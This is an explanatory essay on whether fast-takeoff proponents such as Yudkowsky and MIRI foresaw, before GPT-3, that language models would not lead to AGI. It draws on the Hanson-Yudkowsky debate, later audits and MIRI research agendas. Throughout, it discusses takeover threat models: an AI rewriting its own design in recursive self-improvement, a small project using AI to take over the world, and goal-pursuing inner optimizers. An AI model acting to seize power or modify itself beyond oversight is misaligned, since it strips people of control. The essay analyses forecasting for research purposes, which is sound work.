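# Did fast-takeoff proponents predict before GPT-3 that language models would not lead to AGI?

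## The charge, the reply and what would count as a prediction

Fast takeoff, or "foom", is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence will rise from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within hours to months, most likely inside a single project. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). From 2008 he defended it against the economist Robin Hanson, and MIRI later published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Language models, which learn to predict text, have since come to dominate AI and have improved in fairly regular steps. Many researchers count that regularity as evidence against fast takeoff. Some defenders of the hypothesis answer that language models are a different kind of thing from the AI they had in mind and not on the path to it. Critics call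 this moving the goalposts. The dispute is partly about whether the defenders said anything like this before the progress happened, and old documents can settle that part.

### Takeoff and language models

Both sides are arguing about the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and about how quickly something much smarter would follow. In the debate, Yudkowsky spoke of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 2023). Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who still expects foom, gives days, weeks or maybe months as the usual range in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog summary of the later dispute, puts the upper end at a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

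The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give very different results. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more, and *k* is below 1, one starting improvement yields 1/(1 − *k*) in total, which is a thousand when *k* is 0.999. At 1.001, each round is slightly larger than the last and the total grows without limit. A small change in the AI could therefore greatly change what it does.

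Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who took over the gradualist side from Hanson, replies that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it, and that people will see the effects of the mediocre one. He forecasts that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will complete a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be the strangest period in economic history. Because the forecast is about output, steadily rising test scores cannot directly confirm it.

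A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. This is a form of imitation training, in which a system learns to reproduce what humans wrote or did rather than earning rewards for results such as winning a game. Engineers have improved language models largely by scaling, which means adding data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) with little change to the basic design, or architecture.

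OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained to predict the next word in Internet text. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Gwern Branwen, who set out the case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had expected the returns to be tailing off by that size, but they were not. May 2020 is therefore a sensible cut-off, because anyone who wrote later that text predictors would become widely capable was partly describing what had already happened.

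### The charge and the reply

The charge starts from what the fast-takeoff story implied about the years before takeoff. In Byrnes's summary of the scenario, the new superhuman mind arrives in a world that is much like today's and wholly unprepared. This implies that weaker systems will not have transformed the economy by then. If they do, this part of the story is wrong, whether or not anyone calls those systems AGI.

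Critics add that developments in AI have made the fast-takeoff hypothesis look less likely. In a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Christiano recalled that the debate had been about whether a small group could quickly become powerful enough to take over the world. AI projects had instead grown into billion-dollar efforts, and nine people taking over the world with AI seemed, if anything, less plausible to him than before. 1a3orn argued that anyone who shared Yudkowsky's expectation that clever algorithms would matter far more than hardware would have been very surprised by the years 2012 to 2020, when the computation used in machine-learning runs doubled every six months. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) places such misses in a longer pattern of dramatic and seemingly overconfident beliefs.

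Yudkowsky's own standard of evidence makes the charge harder to dismiss. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a hand-built database of facts meant to give a computer common sense. By 2011 Yudkowsky was saying that each passing year had falsified this hope a little more. 1a3orn agrees, and notes that someone could still coherently say Cyc might succeed one day, but that this claim would not be worth much. A critic can argue the same way about foom. Every year in which AI improves by visible increments is some evidence against the hypothesis. A defender who replies that those increments come from the wrong sort of AI is being coherent, but risks nothing by saying so.

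Defenders of the detour reply argue that fast takeoff concerns agents, not language models. An agent chooses actions for their expected effects on the world. It does so through consequentialist reasoning, working out what each option would bring about, and can do this even for problems no human has solved. A model trained by imitation instead absorbs what people have already worked out, so its progress through the human range depends on how much text and computation its makers can supply. On this view, a smooth curve reflects that supply and is little evidence of how a machine would progress once it could make discoveries unaided and use them to rebuild itself. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, which Astral Codex Ten excerpts, Yudkowsky credited GPT-3 with "a weirdly shallow kind of generality", broad because it had absorbed so many surface patterns but in other respects stupider than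 a chimpanzee.

The proponents' own theory includes the idea of an inner optimizer, a goal-pursuing process that arises inside a trained network without anyone designing it. If predicting text well enough can produce one, a language model may become the kind of system they considered dangerous, and a proponent who worried about this before 2020 had less reason to treat language models as unimportant.

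The date of a claim doesn't determine whether it is true, so the detour reply may be right even if a defender first thought of it in 2023. The date does matter for deciding how much credibility the proponents' view should have lost when language models succeeded.

### Four claims

"They always said language models wouldn't lead to AGI" can mean several things:

1. Language models will stop short of AGI.
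2. AGI will come from a different kind of system.
3. Language models will become widely capable, step by step, before AGI arrives.
4. Such gradual progress would say nothing about takeoff speed.

Claims 1 and 2 are widely held. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists LeCun and the critic Gary Marcus among those who think the field took a wrong turn at language models, and it treats their doubt as a common reason people think AGI is too distant to worry about. A person can hold both claims and expect AGI to arrive slowly, if at all.

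Claim 2 is also loose enough to fit many outcomes. Astral Codex Ten suggests picturing AI methods as a family tree and asking how recent an ancestor AGI and language models will share. It could be the neural networks of the 1950s, the deep learning of about 2010, or the "chain of thought" models of 2024, which reason at length before answering. A forecaster who said only "a different kind of system" could claim success in nearly all of these cases. Claim 1 has a similar problem because the thing it describes keeps changing. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people used to claim language models could think only in a single pass, a limit that researchers have since found ways around.

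The detour reply responds to the observation that broadly useful language models have improved year after year. To have foreseen the reply, a proponent must have predicted something like that improvement (claim 3) and said that it would not matter (claim 4). Someone who wrote in 2015 that AGI needed other methods, but privately expected text predictors to remain toys, would have made claims 1 and 2 and still been surprised by how useful language models became.

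The shock counts against fast-takeoff proponents if they thought widely capable, steadily improving language models were less likely to arrive before AGI than gradualists did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gradualists had given such models a 60% chance and fast-takeoff proponents had given them 20%. The arrival of those models would then shift the odds between the two views threefold toward the gradualists. If the proponents had also said 60%, the odds would not move, and the detour reply would only restate their forecast. If they gave no figure or hint of one, someone who already knows the outcome has to estimate what they would have said, and people are bad at making such estimates in hindsight.

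Claim 4 without claim 3 would have some value, especially from someone who had explained beforehand why progress in imitators is not evidence about agents. But on its own it does not risk being proved wrong. Christiano forecasts steady growth, and Yudkowsky forecasts steady growth until everyone suddenly dies. Astral Codex Ten remarks that the two worlds would look the same until that happened.

A proponent who holds claim 4, and so denies that smooth progress in language models is evidence against a fast takeoff, also cannot count a sudden jump in them as evidence for one. Astral Codex Ten reports that Yudkowsky saw the GPT series as appearing with surprising suddenness, while others saw a trend continuing.

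### A test for old documents

After working through some 700 pages of the foom debate, 1a3orn concluded that the positions people remember from it differ somewhat from the ones actually taken. Because memory is a poor guide here, a statement counts as an advance prediction only if it meets four conditions. It has to be dated before the GPT-3 paper. It has to be public, because nobody can check what even an honest recollection of an office conversation leaves out. It has to be specific enough to pick out systems that learn from human text, or a class that plainly includes them. And it has to rule something out, so that some possible course of events would have counted against it.

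A sentence can sound like claim 2 and still be compatible with every outcome. An invented example, dated 2016, is "Real intelligence will require deep insights that today's machine learning lacks." If language models had failed, its author could have cited the sentence as a correct prediction. If they write software and pass examinations, the author can say that this is not real intelligence. If AGI turns out to be a language model with one new component, the author can say that the component was the deep insight.

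Another invented prediction from the same year reads: "Within ten years, programs that only learn to continue human text will write working software, and they will get better at it every year. None will run a research project unaided. Their steady improvement will be no reason to expect AGI to arrive slowly." This prediction fails if text predictors never become more than toys, or if one of them runs a research project unaided. The last sentence commits the author to disregarding the steady improvement that critics later cited as evidence. It contains claims 3 and 4 and part of claim 1. One sentence like this from a proponent before May 2020 would support the defence more than many remarks about deep insights.

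Zack Davis, another commenter on Jotto999's post, cites a real prediction of this kind, Hanson's forecast that AIs able to read and use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to read and use ordinary human writing. Language models could prove the forecast wrong because it put two events in order, and they did. Hanson was the leading gradualist of 2008, so the failure to foresee language models was not limited to one camp. A proponent's silence about claim 3 is damaging only to the extent that other people did better.

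Davis also warns against the softer method of asking, years later, whose general outlook was "less surprised" by events. 1a3orn scores much of the debate this way and finds Hanson slightly ahead. Davis objects that explaining why you were not surprised is hardly more difficult than arguing for your view in the first place. A reviewer of 1a3orn's post similarly distinguished forecasters from astrologers, who write things that later readers will take as having come true.

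### Who counts as a proponent

The charge applies first to Yudkowsky, then to Soares, Rob Bensinger and others who worked at MIRI, because they argued for fast takeoff, or for research plans that took it seriously, while language models were still obscure. It applies next to sympathetic outsiders such as Byrnes and Thane Ruthenis, who share much of the outlook and argue in their own name. Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that no currently known line of progress will be enough for AGI.

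A single answer for the whole group would be true of none of them. People outside MIRI are the ones who assert claim 1 flatly. On whether language models could go all the way to superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares write on their site that "It isn't clear", and add that their book is a warning about superintelligence, not about language models in particular. A confident sentence from Byrnes is therefore no evidence of what MIRI believed, and a remark by one MIRI researcher does not commit a colleague. The accusation of moving the goalposts also applies only to someone who previously held a different position. Byrnes does not even think that foom requires recursive self-improvement, and he is not responsible for Yudkowsky's 2008 forecasts. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has twelve years of his own published arguments between the start of the Hanson debate and the GPT-3 paper.

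## What the foom debate and the early essays said about architecture

Yudkowsky set out much of his case for fast takeoff in his debate with Hanson. Their book collects their blog posts from late 2008, the transcript of a live debate at Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and a technical paper Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. Much of the argument is about where a mind gets its power. Yudkowsky said it came from the mind's design, or architecture, while Hanson said it came from accumulated knowledge.

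### Ten insights and an old desktop

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky pictured the arrival of AI as "a brain in a box in a basement" (p. 436 of the book). In his scenario, a small team, much like the AI projects of the day, finds some deep new insights, combines them with published science and writes a program clever enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that the field needed about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either" (p. 445). When Hanson objected that a machine would need a great many design advantages to outrun the whole world, Yudkowsky replied that "you just need one or two" (p. 450). By this he meant advantages that would put an AI ahead of everyone else, as some small change had put humans ahead of chimpanzees, whereas the ten were insights people still needed before they could build an AI.

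His evidence came from biology. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk by his account, and its thirty thousand or so genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain (p. 444). Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated only five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have added much complicated machinery (p. 448). He concluded that whatever makes human brains powerful must be fairly simple. This argument limits how complicated a brain's design can be, but not how much the brain must then learn. GPT-3 also has a short design, and its parameter values were learned from text. The biological evidence therefore fits the basement scenario no better than it fits a simple learner that becomes capable only after taking in an enormous amount of human writing.

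Yudkowsky was bolder about hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn's audit of the debate, quotes his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a 2008 desktop, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" (p. 257). In the 2013 paper he ranked the quality of minds above their size and speed, and size and speed above their number (p. 601). He expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he could not rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the start (p. 628). At Jane Street he said government AI projects did not frighten him, because he didn't think the way to make progress was to "throw warm computers at the problem" (p. 466).

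That last remark is the nearest thing in the debate to a forecast about scaling, and what happened up to 2020 counted against it. But Yudkowsky was talking about what would produce AGI, so someone who believes that language models will never lead to AGI can still agree with him. He was also less consistent than the quotations suggest. In 2011 he pointed out that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees are no match for one human. He concluded that enlarging a single brain does far more than putting separate brains in contact (p. 479). Two years later he thought that very little could be learned from the same comparison, since the differences were "almost certainly algorithmic" (p. 613). Selective quotation could therefore make him look like an early believer in bigger networks or the opposite.

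Yudkowsky also expected a threshold. He said that dialing nine-tenths of his telephone number correctly does not reach nine-tenths of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that a design that is nine-tenths human does not produce nine-tenths of a scientist (p. 463). On this view an almost-right AI is almost useless, which explains why the world before takeoff would look so ordinary. In his closing statement he said that the first working prototype would drive events, not a "large existing industry" that depended on incremental improvements (p. 491). This is hard to reconcile with claim 3, that language models would become widely capable, step by step, before AGI. He did not deny claim 3, because he was not discussing language models. But someone who accepted the telephone analogy would not have expected a large industry to be selling machines with much of human ability before any machine had all of it.

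The debate supports the defenders on one point, that the AI Yudkowsky described in 2011 was nothing like a language model. He expected it to do arithmetic immensely faster than a person while perhaps still being slower at basic science (p. 471). It could read and rewrite every part of itself, and would run controlled experiments to find out which of its own mental processes worked best (p. 478). GPT-3, by contrast, was fluent, poor at arithmetic and unable to inspect itself. The detour reply relies on the premise that fast-takeoff proponents had another kind of machine in mind, which is well documented for Yudkowsky. That premise amounts to claim 2, that AGI will come from a different kind of system.

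### Hanson's alternative

Hanson compared a mind to a city. He said that New York's roads and subways are badly placed, but that a better-planned city built in the desert would attract few residents, because a city is made good by the many particular things people do there (p. 446). He thought machines were far behind humans because they lacked the many particular things that human minds contain, and that they would stay behind unless they could somehow "inherit what we have" (p. 443). In his written summary of the 2011 debate, he predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources" and only in small part to architecture (p. 498).

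This is a remarkably good description of how OpenAI made GPT-3. But Hanson expected the content to come from other sources, such as Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, an elegantly designed program that could modify itself but soon stopped improving. Lenat concluded that Eurisko had too little knowledge, and Hanson agreed (p. 473). On this view, people should type in knowledge until a program had enough to read and learn unaided (p. 226).

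Hanson, the leading gradualist, thought the most likely route was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer (p. 461). He conceded that this might bring a sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky feared, because an emulation does nothing useful until it is right, at which point it can do whatever the original person could (p. 462). He did not foresee that a machine could acquire much of what people know by learning to predict their sentences.

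### What they said about language

When the speakers at Jane Street mentioned language, they meant either the ability that let early humans pass on their culture or programming languages. Nobody used the word "corpus" or mentioned Alan Turing or his proposal to judge machines by their conversation. Turing does appear in a footnote to the 2013 paper, as a colleague of the statistician I. J. Good and as one of the two people the Good–Turing estimator is named after. Early language models used that estimator to estimate the frequency of words they had not yet seen.

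Machine learning from large amounts of text came up once in the Jane Street debate, when Hanson mentioned a new essay by Peter Norvig, then at Google. The essay defended statistical methods in the study of language against the linguist Noam Chomsky. Hanson took the lesson to be that getting linguistics right is "just a lot of messy detail" and that no key architecture lies behind it. Yudkowsky did not respond and turned to a question from the audience (p. 475). Days later Hanson cited the essay again, as a case of "mass data beating elegant theories" (p. 498). Yudkowsky did not say during the debate that this kind of learning was a side issue, or that it would go far and not matter, though an unanswered remark in a live debate is weak evidence of his views.

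Yudkowsky did expect an AI to learn from human writing. Once the team in the basement had finished its work, the AI would suck "a lot of information off the Internet", quickly, because it would understand what it read (p. 454). It would not need to go through college when it could "just download it from the Internet" (p. 478). He thought human knowledge had some value, but that any mind with the right design could easily absorb it or work it out again. In his scenario the AI understands before it reads, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-3 whatever understanding it has by training it on text. Hanson's forecast about Cyc also had its steps in the wrong order, but Hanson had stated the order as a forecast. Yudkowsky never said that reading could not come first, and someone who considers GPT-3's understanding shallow can say that his first step, an AI that understands, has yet to happen.

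In the passage most useful to defenders, Yudkowsky conceded to Hanson that "the 'foom' scenario does go out the window" if no architecture could beat the brain, no machine could run faster than it, and an AI could only use the sort of content that civilisation had laboriously built up over thousands of years (p. 452). He found the scenario plausible because he thought a machine might *generate* knowledge millions of times faster than people do.

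The detour reply depends on this same distinction between reproducing what people know and discovering what they do not, which Yudkowsky drew nine years before GPT-3. A defender can fairly say that he never expected foom from a machine confined to human knowledge. However, he offered the point as a description of how he could be wrong, not as a forecast that such machines would come first, become useful and provide no evidence about takeoff. He also meant the conditions to hold together, and language models already fail one of them because they write much faster than people. The passage provides a basis for claim 4 (that such gradual progress would provide no evidence about takeoff speed) but does not support claim 3.

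In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote about Cyc that "Knowledge isn't being able to repeat back English statements" (p. 228), a line that could also be read as an early dismissal of chatbots. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol and see what the program could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play exactly as well as before. He thought Cyc would understand almost nothing, because the meaning of an entry such as "engineer" existed only in the mind of the person reading it.

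Language models do rather well on this test. A model receives arbitrary numerical codes for pieces of text, and it would learn just as much if its makers had assigned the codes differently before training. It learns the relations between the codes itself, whereas people typed them into Cyc by hand. Yudkowsky was therefore objecting to a particular method, and his objection does not apply to programs that find structure in text on their own.

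### The biologist and the text predictor

In one passage, Yudkowsky came closer to a general rule about what a partial AI could do. He wrote that expecting humanlike performance in only one field is like expecting a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A machine can beat people at chess in an inhuman, specialised way, but he thought humanlike performance in biology research would be hard to get "without a whole mind and architecture standing behind it", a mind that could also do other things. He said such research draws on knowledge from many fields, long-range planning in the real world, new hypotheses and very high-level abstractions, and that anything able to replace a person in that job could also learn many others.

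Whether a program that writes fluently on any subject would be progress toward AGI depends on whether writing is more like chess or biology research. If it is like chess, a machine can write in its own specialised way without a general mind, and progress in fluency is little evidence that AGI is getting closer, as the detour reply requires. If writing is like biology research, because a person who writes well about everything must draw on everything, then a fluent program already has a good part of a general mind and is on the way to AGI. Yudkowsky did not say which comparison he would have chosen.

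Yudkowsky had allowed for machines that are narrow and excellent and for machines that are general and humanlike. GPT-3 does not fit either description well. It could attempt almost any written task, but it was unreliable and could take over hardly any jobs. Such a machine is consistent with his rule, but the rule gave no reason to expect one.

Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's rule has to agree that a language model able to replace a biologist would be a general mind. In 2023, 1a3orn considered this part of the debate untested, since no AI could yet plan over long periods. Each piece of research that a language model carries out from start to finish makes it harder to hold both the rule and claim 1, that language models will stop short of AGI.

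### 1a3orn's audit

Judging by whose followers later events would have surprised less, 1a3orn reached these verdicts:

| Statement (Yudkowsky for, Hanson against) | 1a3orn's verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will arrive before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, but only slightly, because both gave very wide ranges of dates |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly |
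| Improvements in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson, clearly |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Too unclear to award |
| Simple architectures will generalise very well | Yudkowsky probably never said so |

The two points about sharing mattered because Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of the others. He argued that even two AIs of the same design, each seeing its first apple, would form concepts that were "effectively written in a different language" (p. 278). Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in a wide variety of forms and then converge, which makes sharing easier (pp. 339–340). AI did converge on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. 1a3orn adds that engineers now adapt language models to handle images without much trouble. They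 can also average the parameters of two image generators derived from the same model and get a sensible blend.

On the role of human knowledge, Yudkowsky has since cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that mastered Go without studying human games. 1a3orn gives this some weight but thinks GPT-4 is the more important case, because it learned so much from human writing. Hanson was closer to right than Yudkowsky if language models matter more to future general intelligence than game-playing programs do, which 1a3orn calls an open question.

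A defender of the detour reply can extend this doubt to most of the table, because Hanson's wins come largely from language models and their relatives. But Yudkowsky himself used the AI of the time as evidence. He pointed to the many incompatible designs on display at AI conferences to show that AI projects would not share their progress (p. 278). In 2011 he told the audience that the leading edge of AI "does not look like the product of an economy among AI projects" (p. 441), and when Hanson described machines improving together, he objected that present-day AI did not look like that (p. 458). None of those programs was close to AGI either. If ordinary AI was good evidence when every project worked alone, it is still evidence now that projects build on one another. This counts against his view that a single project would pull ahead. It has less to do with how fast AI would improve after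 some threshold, which is what the detour reply is usually about.

Yudkowsky later credited himself with the prediction in the last row of the table. After GPT-3 appeared, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson had expected machines to need separate training in many domains. He recalled answering that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet still design cars. He said the outcome had gone further in his direction than his own position had, with a simpler architecture and wider generalisation than he had argued for.

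1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find this argument. The words occur in the 2011 debate, but in other arguments. Hanson contrasts brains with automobiles (p. 445), while Yudkowsky counts the areas of the cerebral cortex (p. 444) and says intelligence is more like a car than a city (p. 487). The book leaves out many of the comments under the original posts, so Yudkowsky may have made the argument in one of them or in conversation.

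He certainly defended generality, though in different words. He asked why evolution had not produced "twenty different species that got good at doing different things" (p. 481), and he spoke of a "core trick called learning" (p. 482). So he correctly remembers which side he took. But the book contains no prediction that one simple network would handle many domains without a whole mind behind it, and the passage about biology research suggests the opposite. His recollection is also hard to reconcile with the detour reply, because if GPT-3 shows who was right about intelligence in 2008, it is evidence about the kind of thing the two men were discussing. Someone could answer that GPT-3 is evidence about how general intelligence is and not about how fast it will grow, but they would have to explain why it bears on only the first question.

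1a3orn's audit favoured Hanson on whether AI advances through a few big insights or many small ones, citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. One commenter replied that the main idea behind the transformer is very simple and that GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 mostly in computing power and engineering. The commenter offered to bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new insights. 1a3orn admitted to being confused on the point and suspected that Hanson and Yudkowsky were as well. An elegant final form of AI would favour Yudkowsky, but many people in many places could still contribute to it, which would favour Hanson. A later reviewer thought that 1a3orn had misread the evidence in several places but still valued the exercise.

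Ben Garfinkel's 2022 review of Yudkowsky's record goes back further and has little to do with language models. Garfinkel found an overconfident prediction at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, such as his early belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel later conceded that he had used the first examples that came to mind and had not properly supported his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky. He still thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident, but on takeoff he narrowed his claim to say that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good reason to be very confident of a fast one, because its advocates had not yet dealt with several obvious counterarguments. One critic replied that a mixed record is to be expected of someone who is early in a new field. Even if Garfinkel is right, being far too sure of foom does not imply a mistake about language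 models.

### The essays on neural networks

Critics have found more direct evidence in what Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks, the technology behind every modern language model. In an October 2007 essay, *The "Outside the Box" Box*, he made fun of people outside the field who always named neural networks as the revolutionary new idea in AI. He called this a cached thought, an answer that people repeat from memory instead of working it out. He wrote that neural networks had been around for three decades and there was "Still no general intelligence."

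He came back to the subject on 17 November 2008, five days after Hanson had opened their debate, in *Logical or Connectionist AI?* ("connectionist" here means based on neural networks). MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, gives the essay's point as being that the two approaches are "just two different designs out of many possible ones". Yudkowsky explained backpropagation, the standard way to train a network. It calculates how much the error in the output, *E*, would change with a small change in each weight, *w*, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

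*w* → *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Engineers train language models by the same principle. Yudkowsky wrote that it involved deeper mathematics than logic-based AI did and that it worked on a wide class of real problems. His quarrel was with the marketing, which presented networks as a rebellion against logic, so that every failure of logical AI seemed to count in their favour. "Ten thousand failures don't tell you what will work," he wrote. In a comment underneath, he added that he was "no fan of neurons".

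The 2008 essay also describes a machine that learned from human text. At a conference, someone had told Yudkowsky that Google's translation program was a triumph for the rebels, since none of its makers spoke Arabic and it had learned to translate Arabic from a massive corpus. He replied that the program probably used well-understood statistical methods, and that its makers' ignorance of Arabic was no more significant than the poor chess of Deep Blue's programmers. Norvig, who was there, told him that the team had started from a true Bayesian calculation and then moved a few steps away from it. In the textbook version of that calculation, the program looks for the English sentence *e* that gives the highest value of

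P(*a* | *e*) × P(*e*)

for an Arabic sentence *a*. The first factor measures how well the two sentences match, and the second how likely *e* is as a piece of English. A program that estimates the second factor is a language model.

The system Yudkowsky compared to a chess computer in November 2008 very probably contained a language model. This weakly supports the idea that he saw text-trained programs as specialised tools rather than steps towards AGI, but he made no forecast about them. He was arguing that the program's success proved nothing about rebellion and logic, and he would presumably have said the same if he had expected such programs to become much more capable.

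The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail when he wrote these essays. Turner collected the most dismissive passages, including one that says such networks resemble biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and thought that someone who expected the networks to succeed would clearly not have written any of them. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, agrees, and adds that the people Yudkowsky mocked for putting their hopes in neural networks because brains are made of neurons were right.

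Vaniver, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, thinks that Turner and Pope misread Yudkowsky's argument. Vaniver reads him as saying, correctly, that a machine does not gain a brain's intelligence by sharing one feature with it. The networks of 2007 did not lead straight to modern AI, since researchers still had to find the right architectures and wait for faster computers. Vaniver also notes that the 2008 essay praises a robot that learned to run with a network of about twenty neurons. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky admired the robot because its builders understood every neuron, whereas nobody understands a language model that well. Vaniver grants that the essays are evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment about which research would succeed, but suspects that Yudkowsky would have kept quiet about any approach he did find promising. Gwern Branwen offers a different defense. He says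 that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, that he objected mainly because they were inscrutable and so very hard to make safe, and that his mistake, like almost everyone's, was about timing.

The best evidence for Branwen's view is Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that neural networks had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades" but were opaque, so users could not tell how they reached their decisions. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with a stock of mature, powerful, public techniques that could be combined into an AI but could not be used to make a safe one. He would have had no reason to fear this if he had been certain that opaque methods would fail.

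Turner's passages are good evidence that Yudkowsky thought little of neural networks' prospects, and the chapter is good evidence that he did not rule them out. But the chapter does not show that he expected them to succeed, and neither source amounts to a forecast. It would be wrong to say that he foresaw deep learning or that he declared it impossible.

The detour reply hardly depends on who is right about the essays. The essays concern what a system is made of, while the reply concerns whether its makers train it to imitate text or to achieve results. Neural networks can be trained for either purpose, as GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero were. Someone who had dismissed neural networks altogether would have dismissed both the text predictors that defenders of fast takeoff call a detour and the agents they fear.

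Bill Hibbard, who read the chapter in draft, had already accused Yudkowsky of conflating these two things. The draft used an article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure, because he had described AI in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) protested that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. He wrote that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of pursuing them, and that Yudkowsky made the same separation when he discussed the goals of AI.

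## What MIRI's research plans and comments on machine learning assumed, 2014 to 2019

MIRI had to decide which research to pay for, and those decisions show which futures its staff took seriously. Between 2014 and 2018 it published two research agendas and a series of strategy updates. If everyone there had been certain that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would never produce AGI, they would have had little reason to work on making deep learning systems safe. But people also prepare for outcomes they consider unlikely, so the plans can show only that MIRI's staff thought deep learning might produce AGI, not that they thought it probably would.

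### A theory of agents

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's first technical agenda in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Before anyone built a powerful agent, they wanted a theory of how a reliable one should reason, and they took computer chess as their precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No real program can do this, but a programmer who knows the ideal can judge whether a shortcut comes close to it.

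The terms "deep learning" and "neural network" do not occur in the agenda, although deep networks had transformed image recognition two years earlier. Soares and Fallenstein did not dismiss such methods. They thought that a system made of "poorly understood heuristics" might reach superintelligence but was unlikely to be aligned, that is, to reliably pursue goals that are good for people. They also deliberately chose topics that few other researchers were studying, so the omission of deep learning, which many were studying, does not show that they thought it unimportant.

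They did discuss prediction in its purest form. In a problem posed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, a learner sees one bit at a time from an unknown source and has to predict the next. Solomonoff's ideal learner considers every program that could have produced the bits so far and gives shorter programs more weight. The total weight of a sequence *x* is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. The learner's probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*). A language model does something similar, and much cruder, with pieces of text. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that computer intelligence is "not simply an induction problem", because an agent must also act. They went on to a version by Marcus Hutter in which the machine's outputs affect what it sees next, and its score depends on reward.

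A defender of the detour reply can cite this as an early public statement of the difference between predictors and agents. But it is about what a full definition of intelligence must include. It leaves open whether engineers could turn a good predictor into an agent, and whether a predictor could become very useful first.

Soares and Fallenstein mentioned language when they explained which research people could leave to machines. They gave computer vision and natural language processing as examples, since an intelligent agent would have its own reasons to improve those tools. In this picture the agent is intelligent before it improves its command of language, much as Yudkowsky's imagined AI of 2011 understood the world before it read the Internet. But Soares and Fallenstein were dividing up work, not forecasting an order of events. Critics later said MIRI had assumed that AI would fail to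 understand people, but Soares and Fallenstein did not assume this. They warned that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended would still need a reason to do it.

### Planning for machine learning to succeed

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that three people, half of its research team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on the narrower case in which techniques like those then used in machine learning "succeed in creating AGI". It described its general agenda as "agnostic" on whether AGI would resemble such systems, and added that recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be very powerful and general. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a talk that August, listed two assumptions behind the work: future AI might be much like the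 machine learning of the time, and AGI might come soon.

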